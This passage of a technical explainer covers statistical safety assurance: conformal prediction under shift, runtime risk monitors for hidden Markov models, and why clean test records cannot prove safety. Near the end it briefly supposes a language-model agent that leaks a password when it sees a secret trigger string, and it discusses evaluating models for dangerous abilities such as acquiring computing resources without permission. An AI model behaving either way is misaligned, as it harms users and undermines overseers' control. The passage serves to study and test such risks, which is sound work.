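| Quadcopter with more noise | 0.25 | 70% | 49.6% | 80.5% |
| Unstable oscillator | 0.225 | 77% | 55.7% | 95.9% |

The correction was necessary in all three cases, and it worked because Hashemi and colleagues had estimated the size of the shift from 300,000 runs of the changed system. Zhao and colleagues used 500 runs for their estimate. A company with that many deployment runs could estimate the crash probability directly from them. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that engineers in robust control commonly assume a known limit on this kind of shift. Such a limit is easier to justify for a physical quantity, such as the weight of a load, than for the distance between two distributions of complete runs.

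Longer runs make the problem worse. If the distributions for each step differ by up to 0.001, the distance between the distributions over 200-step runs can reach 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 0.18. *Linear Distances between Markov Chains* (2016) shows that without a step limit, arbitrarily small differences in transition probabilities can produce a distance of 1. It also proves that no statistical procedure that is certain to finish can estimate the distance to a chosen precision for every pair of chains.

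### Checking whether a model fits a new environment

Peper and colleagues use data from the new environment to check whether an existing model of perception still applies. Their guarantee has three parts:

- *Confidence in the abstraction.* With confidence at least 1 − α, the interval MDP built from the training data contains the real system in its original environment.
- *Safety within the abstraction.* Every system that the interval MDP contains has the desired property with probability at least 1 − β.
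- *Fit of the new environment.* Given the new data, the system in the new environment lies within the interval MDP with posterior probability at least 1 − γ.

If the new system does lie within the interval MDP, the safety bound 1 − β applies to it as well.

For the third part, the program starts from a uniform prior in each bin and updates it with the new observations. It then draws many sets of perception probabilities from the posterior and counts how many fall within the old intervals. Suppose a detector found the obstacle in 180 of 200 training images, which gives an interval of 0.85 to 0.94. If it finds the obstacle in 88 of 100 new images, the posterior probability that its true detection rate lies in this interval is about 0.75. If it finds only 60, this probability is practically zero.

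Peper and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated agent that must come within 2 units of a waypoint without hitting a barrier. The guaranteed probability of success ranged from 0.69 to 0.84, depending on the starting position. In four new data sets from the original environment, the fit was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments with a constant error added to the agent's position estimates, the fit was 0.0000, and the agent's actual success rate fell from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%.

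The method clearly separated the two groups, but these were easy cases because the added error was at least 2.45 units, more than the radius of the target area. Peper and colleagues left out environments with smaller errors because they could not tell whether those environments still belonged to the model.

In the second test, a car has to reach the top of a hill within 200 steps, using a network that estimates its position from noisy images. The guaranteed probability of success was 0.9991, but only from starting points such as 0.25 units from the goal at top speed, about four steps away. This is little evidence of how the car would perform in the usual task, where it starts in the valley and has to build up momentum. Peper and colleagues also measured the fit only for new images with the same amount of noise, so this test did not involve a changed environment.

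The overall fit is the median over all bins. Peper and colleagues chose it because bins with few new observations make the minimum very low. The median works well as a warning sign, but it does not support the guarantee, which requires the new system to fit in every bin that matters. With a median of 0.7, almost half of the bins could have a fit of zero. Even the minimum would be too optimistic, because the probability that all bins fit can be much lower than the probability for any single bin. If each of the 576 bins in the waypoint task fits with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the probability that all of them fit is 0.99⁵⁷⁶ ≈ 0.003.

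### Violations that deployment cannot observe directly

The most direct remedy is to count violations in deployment, but this requires recognizing them. Take the bumper sensor from the section on observations, which misses one in five collisions, and suppose that it also raises a false alarm on 1% of runs without a collision. Its sensitivity s, the probability of an alarm on a run with a crash, is 0.8. Its specificity t, the probability of no alarm on a run without one, is 0.99. If p is the crash probability, the share of runs with an alarm is

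a = sp + (1 − t)(1 − p).

For p = 0.00249, this gives 0.0020 + 0.0100 = 0.0120. About 1.2% of runs raise an alarm, and five in six alarms are false. In the mountain town, the alarm rate would be 2.6%, so an eightfold increase in crashes would only about double the number of alarms.

Solving for p gives

p = (a + t − 1) / (s + t − 1).

The formula is exact if the company knows s and t, but when crashes are rare, a small error in the specificity t changes the result greatly. The table shows the result for the same alarm rate and different assumed values of t.

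| Assumed specificity | Calculated crash probability |
|---|---|
| 0.988 | 0 |
| 0.989 | 0.0012 |
| 0.990 | 0.0025 |
| 0.991 | 0.0038 |
| 0.995 | 0.0088 |

With a specificity of 0.988, the sensor would produce the same alarm rate even if there were no crashes. More deployment runs would not distinguish these cases, because they only make the estimate of the alarm rate more precise. The sensitivity matters much less, since any value between 0.7 and 0.9 would give a crash probability between 0.0022 and 0.0029.

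Measuring the specificity well enough takes a lot of data. If a test with 1,000 safe runs produced ten false alarms, the 95% interval for the specificity is 0.982 to 0.995, and the crash probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.009. Estimating the specificity to within 0.001 would take about 38,000 safe runs, and the crash probability could still be anywhere from 0.0012 to 0.0038.

The specificity may also change between testing and deployment. If snow on the bumper doubles the false-alarm rate to 2% while the crash probability stays at 0.00249, the formula with the old specificity gives 0.015, about six times the true value.

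Having someone review every alarm is often better. In 100,000 runs with the original mix of conditions, a reviewer would look at about 1,200 alarms and confirm about 200 crashes. After this review, the specificity no longer matters, and the confirmed crashes give a lower bound on the crash probability even if the sensitivity is unknown. The remaining 50 crashes are among the 98,800 runs without an alarm, about one in 2,000, so finding them by random checks takes much more work.

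Random checks are practical if a computer can do them. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) describes a system that predicts whether the failure of one component would overload a power grid, and skips the full calculation for cases that look safe. In each time window, the system runs the full calculation on a fresh sample of cases and uses the results to decide which others it can skip. The guarantee still holds when conditions change, even if the controller causes the change, because it does not rely on old data. To keep the total error probability across H windows to at most δ, the system allows δ/H in each.

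## Estimating risk at run time from observations

SMC estimates the delivery vehicle's crash probability at 0.00249, averaged over all test runs. A monitor instead estimates the risk of the current run from the sensor readings so far.

Suppose the vehicle brakes hard once before it leaves the depot, and its wheels slip in this test on 60% of icy runs and 5% of dry ones. (These two figures play the same role as the bumper sensor's sensitivity and false-alarm rate.) If 2% of runs are icy, a slip has probability 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.061, and the probability of ice after a slip is 0.012 / 0.061 = 0.197. Assume also that, on a given kind of road, a crash is equally likely with or without a slip in the test. The risk after a slip is then

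0.197 × 0.10 + 0.803 × 0.0005 = 0.020.

The table repeats the calculation for the mountain town, where 20% of runs are icy.

| Icy runs | Probability of ice after a slip | Risk after a slip | Risk without a slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.197 | 0.020 | 0.0013 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.010 |

If the company sets the alarm threshold at 0.05, a monitor set to a 2% share of ice never raises an alarm after the brake test. With the correct share for the mountain town, it would raise one after every slip. The sensor and the reading are the same in both cases, so the alarm depends on the assumed mixture.

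The risk estimate also depends on the independence assumption. If worn tires cause both slips and crashes, and every crash on ice happens in a run with a slip, the crash probability on ice after a slip is 0.10 / 0.60 = 0.167. The overall risk after a slip is then 0.033 instead of 0.020.

### Filtering

During a trip, new readings keep arriving and the road can change. The usual model is a hidden Markov model (HMM), a Markov chain in which each state produces observations with fixed probabilities and the monitor receives only the observations. Filtering updates a belief after each observation, as in the belief MDP. The monitor uses the transition probabilities to predict the probability of each next state, multiplies each prediction by the probability that the state produces the observation, and divides the results by their sum.

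The monitor then averages the risk over the belief. If b(s) is the current probability of state s and r(s) is the probability of a crash within, say, the next 20 steps from s, the estimate is the sum of b(s)·r(s) over all states. A model checker can calculate r(s) in advance. Researchers call a sequence of observations a trace, and they call this average the trace risk.

*Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) gives the example of a car on a road with dry and icy stretches. After a dry stretch, the car reaches an icy one with probability 0.9 and slides off the road with probability 0.1. After an icy stretch, the next is dry with probability 0.5 and icy with probability 0.25, and the car slides off with probability 0.25. A car that slides off stays off. The sensor reports dry road correctly but reports "icy" both on ice and off the road.

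The car starts on a dry stretch. After one "icy" reading, it is off the road with probability 0.1. The monitor predicts that at the next step the car will be on a dry stretch with probability 0.45, on an icy stretch with probability 0.225, and off the road with probability 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.325. A second "icy" reading rules out the dry stretch, so the probability of being off the road rises to 0.325 / 0.55 ≈ 0.59.

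Each update takes one pass through the model's transitions, so filtering an HMM is fast.

### Choices without probabilities

*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) considers an airplane about to land while maintenance vehicles move near the runway. The probability that a driver will cross the runway may be unknown, so the model is an MDP that leaves the drivers' choices open. The trace risk is then the highest risk over all the ways the drivers could choose.

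In an HMM, each observation turns one belief into one new belief, but in a model with open choices, an observation can produce a separate belief for every combination of choices in the states the system might be in. Junges and colleagues proved that a monitor can ignore any belief that is a mixture of others, but the number of remaining beliefs may still grow exponentially. In their example, the system enters one of n branches at random, and an unobserved choice in each branch leads to a "high" or a "low" state. Every combination of highs and lows gives a different belief, so 2n + 1 states can produce 2ⁿ beliefs, or over a billion from 61 states when n = 30.

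The monitor cannot keep just the belief with the highest current risk, because later observations may make another belief riskier. It also cannot round small probabilities to zero. Suppose the probability of ice is 0.0085 after a brake test without a slip. If the monitor rounds this to zero, later slips cannot raise it, because each update multiplies the old value.

Junges and colleagues avoid this growth by calculating the risk for one complete trace at a time. Their program makes a copy of the model for each observation in the trace. If a run reaches a state that does not match the observation, it goes back to the start. From each state s in the last copy, the run ends in "harm" with probability r(s) and in "no harm" otherwise. Restarting the mismatched runs has the same effect as discarding them, so the probability of "harm" is the trace risk. For a slip in the brake test, a run slips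 and then crashes with probability 0.00122, and it starts again with probability 0.939:

x = 0.00122 + 0.939x, so 0.061x = 0.00122 and x = 0.020.

With open choices, a model checker finds the highest such probability by solving a linear program with one unknown for each state in each copy. It doesn't have to list beliefs, because it only has to find the choices that maximize this risk for this trace. The running time is polynomial in the size of the original model and the length of the trace, although the model made of these copies grows with every observation.

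Junges and colleagues tested both methods on 50 simulated traces per task, with a limit of one second per observation. The table shows how many traces each method completed up to 500 observations.

| Task | States | Filtering | Unrolled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, simple sensor | 20,910 | 50 | 50 |
| Airport, sensor with two internal states | 20,232 | 0 | 50 |
| The same, finer grid | 41,820 | 0 | 11 |
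| Robot with a hidden direction | 377,101 | 50 | 45 |
| Robot visible only at close range | 2,161 | 1 | 49 |

Filtering works well when the observations leave only a few possible states, even if the model is large. For the unrolled model, a faster but numerically less robust solver raised one figure from 11 to 50 but lowered another from 49 to 35.

Taking the highest risk over all choices can also make good evidence useless. Suppose a driver either waits or crosses the runway, and a camera reports "clear" with probability 0.99 if the driver waits and 0.01 if the driver crosses. If both choices are equally likely beforehand, a "clear" report lowers the probability of crossing to 0.01. If the model leaves the choice open, the highest probability of crossing is still 1, because a driver who always crosses could also produce this report. An engineer who can justify even a rough limit on the probability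 of crossing should therefore put it in the model. If that limit is 0.1, the highest probability after a "clear" report is about 0.001.

### Compact monitors verified in advance

Van der Maas and Junges move the calculation from run time to the design stage. Their monitor is a finite automaton, a table that gives the next internal state for each observation and marks the states that raise an alarm. For the car on the icy road, with an alarm threshold of 0.25 and up to three readings, the correct rule is to raise an alarm after two "icy" readings in a row.

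The program builds a candidate automaton from the risks of individual traces. A verifier then searches all traces up to a fixed length for one on which the automaton misses an alarm or raises a false one. If it finds one, the program uses that trace to correct the automaton, and the verifier searches again. The search is coNP-complete, and its running time can rise steeply with trace length. For the three-state car model, checking for false alarms took at most a second for 10 readings but 1,246 seconds for 25.

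Monitors were proved correct on sets of up to about 10²² traces. When a test on up to 100,000 sampled traces replaced the verifier, the resulting monitors missed alarms in 6 of 38 benchmarks. Monitors became two to five times smaller when either answer was allowed for risks between 0.1 and 0.35. The correctness proofs all assume that the HMM is correct.

### Learned models that overestimate the risk

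If the probabilities are unknown, a program can learn them from simulated runs, as ProbGuard does. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn an interval for each probability and report the highest risk compatible with the intervals. In the brake test, if the share of icy runs is only known to be between 2% and 20%, such a monitor reports a risk of 0.075 after a slip. The monitor can compute this highest risk on the unrolled model in polynomial time, because picking a value within an interval works like an open choice.

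Skurka and colleagues call a monitor cautious if it never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor based on the true HMM. Theirs is cautious whenever the true HMM lies within the learned intervals. But the learning method does not guarantee this at any stated confidence. It treats the old limits of an interval as if they came from a certain number of earlier observations and averages them with the new data. Suppose the limits start at 0.01 and 0.99 with a weight of five observations, and the transition then occurs in 9 of 90 visits. The new limits are

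(5 × 0.01 + 9) / 95 = 0.095 and (5 × 0.99 + 9) / 95 = 0.147.

The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the same data is much wider, from about 0.05 to 0.18. The learned limits converge to the true probability as the number of runs grows.

In the experiments, the monitor rarely underestimated the risk. Its false-alarm rate stayed close to that of the ideal monitor, which suggests that it wasn't simply exaggerating every risk. An HMM that used plain frequencies instead of intervals underestimated the risk on almost half the traces of one benchmark. The errors were usually small, but in a model with rarely visited states, the HMM rated some highly dangerous traces as nearly safe.

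Skurka and colleagues also trained two model-free monitors, which predict the risk directly from the observations, on the same amount of data. One used regression and the other a neural network with conformal prediction, and both were much less accurate than the interval method. The comparison favors the interval method, because it was given the list of states and possible transitions and because the neural monitor was designed for systems without random behavior. On one benchmark, regression took 0.003 milliseconds per estimate, while the interval method took 20 milliseconds.

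When Skurka and colleagues withheld some state variables from the learner, the interval monitor underestimated many risks in a board game. The intervals account for uncertain probabilities but not for missing states. Of the experiments on the two largest benchmarks, one did not finish within 12 hours, and in the other all learned monitors were far from the ideal one.

### Detecting a wrong model

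A program can also check during operation whether the assumed model still fits. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this by betting against the model. Before each observation, the program assigns a payoff to every possible outcome, so that the average payoff is at most 1 under every probability distribution the model allows. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by the payoff of each observed outcome. If the program raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the operation lasts, as with confidence sequences.

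Suppose the company applies this to its brake tests. Its model predicts a slip in 6.1% of runs, but in the mountain town the true share is 16%. A good bet multiplies the stake by 0.16 / 0.061 = 2.62 after a slip and by 0.84 / 0.939 = 0.895 otherwise. The stake then grows by about 6% per run and typically reaches 20 after about 50 runs, during which the company can expect only one crash. Choosing these multipliers requires knowing the true share, so Kurečka and colleagues spread the stake over many different bets. In 925 tests across 23 environments, this approach generally detected mismatches sooner than earlier methods.

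The program can only detect changes that affect the observations. If the mountain roads were steeper but no icier, crashes would become more likely, but the share of slips would stay the same and the stake would not grow.

### Neural predictive monitoring

When a system is too complex for filtering, a neural network can predict danger directly from recent readings. *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2021) presents an early version of this method for incomplete observations. The systems it covers have no randomness apart from sensor noise, so each state determines whether the system will reach an unsafe state within a fixed time, and a simulator can label each training example with one run.

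Cairoli and colleagues compared a network that classifies the readings directly as "safe" or "unsafe" with a design that first reconstructs the states from the readings and then classifies them. The second design was usually somewhat more accurate, with 98.4% correct predictions instead of 96.3% for an inverted pendulum. Both designs exceeded 99.6% for a helicopter model with 28 variables, even though the monitor received only the altitude. A prediction took less than a microsecond, whereas SMC would require new simulations at every step.

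Conformal prediction adds a guarantee to these predictions. The program calculates an error score for each of several thousand calibration examples. For a new sequence of readings, it calculates the score for each of the two possible labels and discards any label whose score is among the highest 5% of the calibration scores. The remaining set contains the correct label with probability about 95%. If both labels remain, the monitor can treat the case as undecided. For the helicopter, the set contained the correct label in 95.0% of tests with both designs.

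The proof requires the calibration examples and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Successive windows from the same trip do not meet this condition, although Cairoli and colleagues found that coverage remained close to the target in practice. Retraining on difficult cases also invalidates the proof, because it changes the distribution of the calibration data. A tutorial on the method, *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023), describes systems with both partial observability and open choices as an open problem.

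### Coverage on average and in a hidden condition

The conformal guarantee is an average over all cases. Only 0.249% of the delivery vehicle's runs end in a crash, so a monitor that always predicts "safe" is right in 99.75% of runs and meets a 95% guarantee without ever warning of a crash. Cairoli and colleagues describe a standard remedy: calibrate each label separately, so that the guarantee also holds among the unsafe cases. A 95% guarantee then needs at least 19 crashes in the calibration data, which takes about 7,600 runs to collect.

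Separate labels do not solve the same problem for hidden conditions. Suppose a program predicts the vehicle's braking distance, and conformal prediction adds a safety margin. Of 1,000 calibration runs, 980 are on dry roads, with errors below 2 meters, and 20 are on ice, with errors above 5 meters. For 95% coverage, the margin is the 951st smallest error. The 20 errors on ice are the largest, so the margin comes from a dry run and is below 2 meters. It covers about 97% of dry runs and none of the icy ones, or 95% overall. More calibration runs with the same mix would not help. In the mountain town, overall coverage would fall to about 78%.

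In *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025) calibrate separately for each mode of behavior, such as turning left or going straight, so that accurate predictions in common modes cannot offset errors in rare ones. This requires calibration runs labeled with their mode. For the braking distance, the margin for ice would be the largest of the 20 errors on ice, and with fewer than 19 icy runs there would be no finite margin.

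The vehicle still has to choose a margin without being able to detect ice. Always using the larger margin is safe on both kinds of road, but it makes the vehicle brake too early on 98% of runs. A classifier could choose the margin, but its mistakes would weaken the guarantee. Cairoli and colleagues warn of a similar loss of coverage when an approximate classifier supplies the mode labels.

A guarantee for every individual case would be stronger, but Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) note in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that it is impossible to achieve exactly without assumptions about the distribution. According to *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025), a method that gave this guarantee for continuous measurements such as temperature would have to return a trivial answer, such as every possible value. Even correct coverage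 for every possible sensor reading would not be enough here, because only 0.85% of runs without a slip in the brake test are icy. A margin could cover 95% of the runs without a slip and still fail on all the icy ones.

The company can look for such failures afterward if it obtains weather records for its runs. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier to predict when the interval will contain the true value. If the classifier does better on new data than a constant prediction of 95%, coverage is uneven, and the difference gives a lower bound on the average deviation from 95%. In the braking example, this deviation is only 0.038 because icy runs are rare. Checking the icy runs separately reveals more. If the margin fails in each of 20 new icy runs, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for coverage on ice runs from 0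 to 0.17.

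## Why runs without a violation do not prove an invariant

If each run of the delivery vehicle ends in a crash with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of n runs without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. The vehicle's true crash probability is 0.00249, so an engineer who tests it in 1,000 runs has about an 8% chance of seeing no crash (0.99751¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.083).

### The upper bound from a clean record

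The same formula gives an upper bound on the crash probability. The 95% bound is the value of p at which n clean runs would have a probability of only 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is about 3/n because ln 0.05 is close to −3. For 1,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.0030. (The Clopper-Pearson interval for the same data ends at 0.0037 because it reserves half of the 5% for errors in the other direction.) Showing that p is below one in a million takes about three million clean runs. An invariant requires p to be exactly 0, and the bound never reaches 0 for any n.

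The bound looks small because it applies to a single run. The probability of at least one crash in the next n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p equals the bound, this is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, whatever n is. After a million clean trips, a company still cannot exclude, at 95% confidence, a 95% probability of at least one crash in the next million. For m future runs, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(m/n):

| Future runs | Upper bound on the probability of at least one violation |
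|---|---|
| n/100 | 0.03 |
| n/10 | 0.26 |
| n | 0.95 |
| 10n | almost 1 |

To bring this bound down to 0.05, the company needs about 58 clean test runs for every future run. The vehicle may be much safer than the bound, but the clean record alone doesn't show that.

An invariant must also hold for any number of steps. If every step has the same probability q of a violation, the probability of at least one violation in k steps is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, which approaches 1 as k grows. With q at one in a million, a controller that makes ten decisions per second has a 50% chance of a violation within about 19 hours and a 95% chance within three and a half days. After n steps without a violation, q could still be as high as 3/n, so the upper bound on the probability of an eventual violation is 1 for every n.

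A violation is not certain if the risk per step falls quickly enough. If the risk were 0.01 in the first step and halved at each step after that, the total risk would stay below 0.02 however long the system ran. But a run of any length without a violation is also compatible with a small risk that never falls.

The same arithmetic applies to conversations with a language model. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that stays safe in each turn with probability at least 0.95. Multiplying these probabilities guarantees that the whole conversation is safe with probability only 0.60 over 10 turns, 0.36 over 20 and 0.08 over 50. Requiring a probability of 0.9 would limit the conversation to two turns.

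### Violations that sampling misses

Some violations occur only on extremely rare inputs. Suppose a controller reads a 32-bit number and fails for exactly one of its 4.3 billion values. A million runs with random values have a probability of about 0.0002 of finding the failure.

With continuous quantities, a possible violation can have probability 0, so even a proof that the violation probability is 0 would not establish the invariant. For example, if the controller fails only when it starts exactly 25 meters from an obstacle, and the simulator draws the starting distance from a continuous distribution, the failure has probability 0 but is still possible. The earlier argument that an "always" property with probability 1 holds on every run does not apply here, because it requires each possible step to have a positive probability.

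Testers sometimes infer how a system would perform in cases they haven't run. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) proposes a certification method that treats a vehicle as less likely to fail a case the more neighboring cases it has passed. This is reasonable if the vehicle's behavior changes gradually from one case to the next, but it would miss a failure that occurs only in a single untested case.

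An adversary can reliably cause a violation that is rare in random testing. Suppose a language-model agent reveals a password whenever a message contains one particular string of eight lowercase letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who knows the string succeeds every time. More random tests would only give a more precise estimate of how often random strings trigger the leak, which is irrelevant to this attack.

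Liu and colleagues define safety over k turns as the lowest probability that the conversation stays safe against any adversary in a given class, where the adversary observes the state of the conversation before writing each message. Their formal guarantee covers small edits to reference messages, limited to five characters in the main experiments, but not attacks that gradually steer the conversation toward a harmful request. The guarantee depends partly on a minimum probability that a turn preserves most of the safety margin, and this minimum must hold in every safe state and against every adversary in the class. Liu and colleagues estimated it from samples in their experiments, but sampling cannot rule out a state or an edit for which the probability is lower.

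A hidden cause shared by all test runs can also prevent violations from appearing. Suppose one vehicle in ten leaves the factory with a wiring fault that makes it crash on every trip, and the engineer makes all 1,000 test runs with the same vehicle. With probability 0.90, that vehicle has no fault and no run ends in a crash. The bound is then 0.003, although a trip with a randomly chosen vehicle ends in a crash with probability 0.10. The bound fails because it requires independent runs, and the outcomes of all 1,000 runs depend on whether one vehicle has the fault.

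Finally, a dangerous transition may never occur in the sample. Suppose the vehicle switches to a backup computer with probability 0.00001 per step, and the backup computer cannot brake. The probability that 10,000 recorded steps contain no switch is 0.90. A Markov chain learned from such a recording lacks the backup state, so a model checker that explores the whole chain will wrongly report that the vehicle can always brake. Without a step limit, ruling out such transitions requires a list of the possible transitions or an assumed minimum probability, as Kueffner and colleagues note.

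### Littlewood and Strigini's argument

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) gave the classic statement of these limits for software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They started from the requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

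Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. They assumed that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, and they described the prior belief by two numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability of another t hours without a failure after t₀ clean hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t). This is 1/2 when t = t₀, so a thousand clean hours give an even chance of another thousand. To expect a median of 10⁹ hours until the next failure, the observer would first need to see 10⁹ clean hours.

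A strong prior belief can replace most of this testing, but then the tests contribute very little. For a = 1, the median time to the next failure is b + t₀ hours. If the target is a million hours and only 1,000 hours are available for testing, b has to be 999,000, which means the observer must have believed in a median of 999,000 hours before the test began.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether a good development process could justify such a belief. If a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects and nothing else is known about it, its expected probability of success in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the new product still has about an 8% chance of missing its target. Removing faults one by one does not solve the problem either. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation.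 A repair can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program requires another long period without failures.

The argument concerns how much evidence testing can provide and sets no universal limit. In their 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who had attributed to them a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand. They acknowledged that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. As the number of tests grows, however, doubts about the simulator and the program that labels each run as correct or faulty become the main limit.

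### How much prior evidence helps

Later researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference, which uses prior evidence without requiring a complete prior distribution. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the system meets its design goal. The method then uses the least favorable prior distribution compatible with this statement.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to self-driving cars. They asked how many miles a car must drive without a fatality before an assessor can be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers, who had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. The design goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers.

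| Prior evidence | Miles without a fatality |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary confidence bound) | 275 million |
| 90% confidence in the design goal | 69 million |
| 10% confidence in the design goal | 476 million |

The least favorable prior in the second row puts a probability of 0.9 on a car that just meets the goal and 0.1 on one slightly worse than human drivers. The odds in favor of the good car are 9 to 1, but 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so driving without a fatality has to improve the odds by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. In the third row, the odds start at 1 to 9 and have to improve by a factor of 171.

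The prior evidence might come from verifying a simple backup system that can bring the car to a safe stop. But no number of clean miles supports a claim stricter than the design goal, because the least favorable prior gives no probability to a car better than the goal.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a program has no fault and so never violates the invariant. The remaining 10% could correspond to a fault that causes failures so rarely that a clean record is almost as likely with it as without it. In that worst case, clean runs leave the assessor's confidence in the invariant at 90%.

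Clean runs are more useful for predicting a limited number of future runs. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derived the lowest probability of future success compatible with such partial beliefs. Let u be the probability that the faulty version of the program passes n runs. After n clean runs, the probability of n more is

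(0.9 + 0.1u²) / (0.9 + 0.1u).

The probability that as many future runs as were observed will also be free of violations is lowest at u = 0.487, where it equals 0.974. Here u is the chance that a system able to violate the invariant would pass every observed run. For an observer without prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives only 0.5. With ten times as many future runs, the lowest value is 0.927, and it never falls below 0.90 for any number of future runs. This floor comes entirely from the observer's prior confidence that the invariant holds.

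*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses reasoning of this kind to explain how regulators can certify a new aircraft after roughly 1,000 test flights, although the type may eventually make more than 100 million. The initial evidence only has to support the first six months of operation with a small fleet. If those flights, which carry passengers, are free of failures, they count as evidence for operating a larger fleet over the next six months.

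### When clean runs lower confidence

More clean runs can even make a safety claim less credible. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) studies assessors who are unsure whether test runs are independent. Failures may cluster because one failure corrupts the program's memory or because a series of similar inputs triggers the same fault. If the assessor's initial confidence is too low, more clean runs eventually reduce it.

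The following example shows how this can happen. A company requires a crash probability below 0.001 per trip, averaged over its fleet. An engineer considers two possible designs:

- In the good design, every trip ends in a crash with probability 0.0001, independently of the others.
- In the bad design, one vehicle in 100 has a fault that makes it crash on every trip, and the other vehicles never crash.

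The engineer is initially 90% confident that the design is good and tests a single vehicle. The good design produces 10,000 clean trips with probability 0.37 and the bad one with probability 0.99. After such a record, confidence in the good design falls to

0.9 × 0.37 / (0.9 × 0.37 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.77.

After 30,000 clean trips it is 0.31. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes the general mechanism, in which dependence between tests, in the worst case, makes a clean record likely even though the system is unreliable. Testing 1,000 different vehicles once each would distinguish the two designs much better.

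Something similar can occur when a car moves to a second city. Zhao and colleagues considered a car with 69 million clean miles in the first city. If the assessor is 99% confident that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs another 19 million clean miles there. At 80% confidence, it needs 170 million, more than the first city required, because the assessor has no direct evidence about the design goal in the second. Beyond a certain point, additional clean miles in the first city increase the requirement further, because they suggest that the first city is exceptionally safe, which gives more weight to the possibility that the second is worse.

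*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) reports a related calculation in which evidence from winter driving modestly reduced the testing needed for summer. Given 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replaced about 120 summer ones, and each further winter scenario added less.

A log may count a safety monitor's errors without distinguishing false alarms from missed hazards. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to interpret them conservatively.

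### Failed attempts at milestones

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they test for dangerous abilities. A task such as acquiring computing resources without permission may take many steps, and a model may almost never complete it in a test. In 2024, Phuong and others therefore introduced a method that divides the task into milestones and starts the model from a prepared state before each one.

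*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what a record of nothing but failures shows about later use. In its example, a task has four milestones and the model fails all ten attempts at each. The question is how many attempts, each at a single milestone, the model could make in deployment before the risk of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

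If all four milestones have the same success probability p, the probability of 40 failures is (1 − p)⁴⁰. Setting this to 0.025 gives p = 0.088. Unequal probabilities also fit the record, but the product of the four is largest when they are equal. The probability of four successes in a row is therefore at most 0.088⁴, or about 0.00006.

The number of permitted attempts depends on what happens after a failure:

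- *A failure erases all progress.* To complete the task, the model needs four successes in a row. In B attempts, such a series can start in at most B − 3 places, so the risk is at most (B − 3) × 0.00006. This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact computer-assisted calculation extends the limit to 185.
- *The model keeps its progress.* It then needs any four successes among its B attempts. With p = 0.088, the probability is 0.8% for ten attempts and 1.2% for eleven, so the limit is ten.

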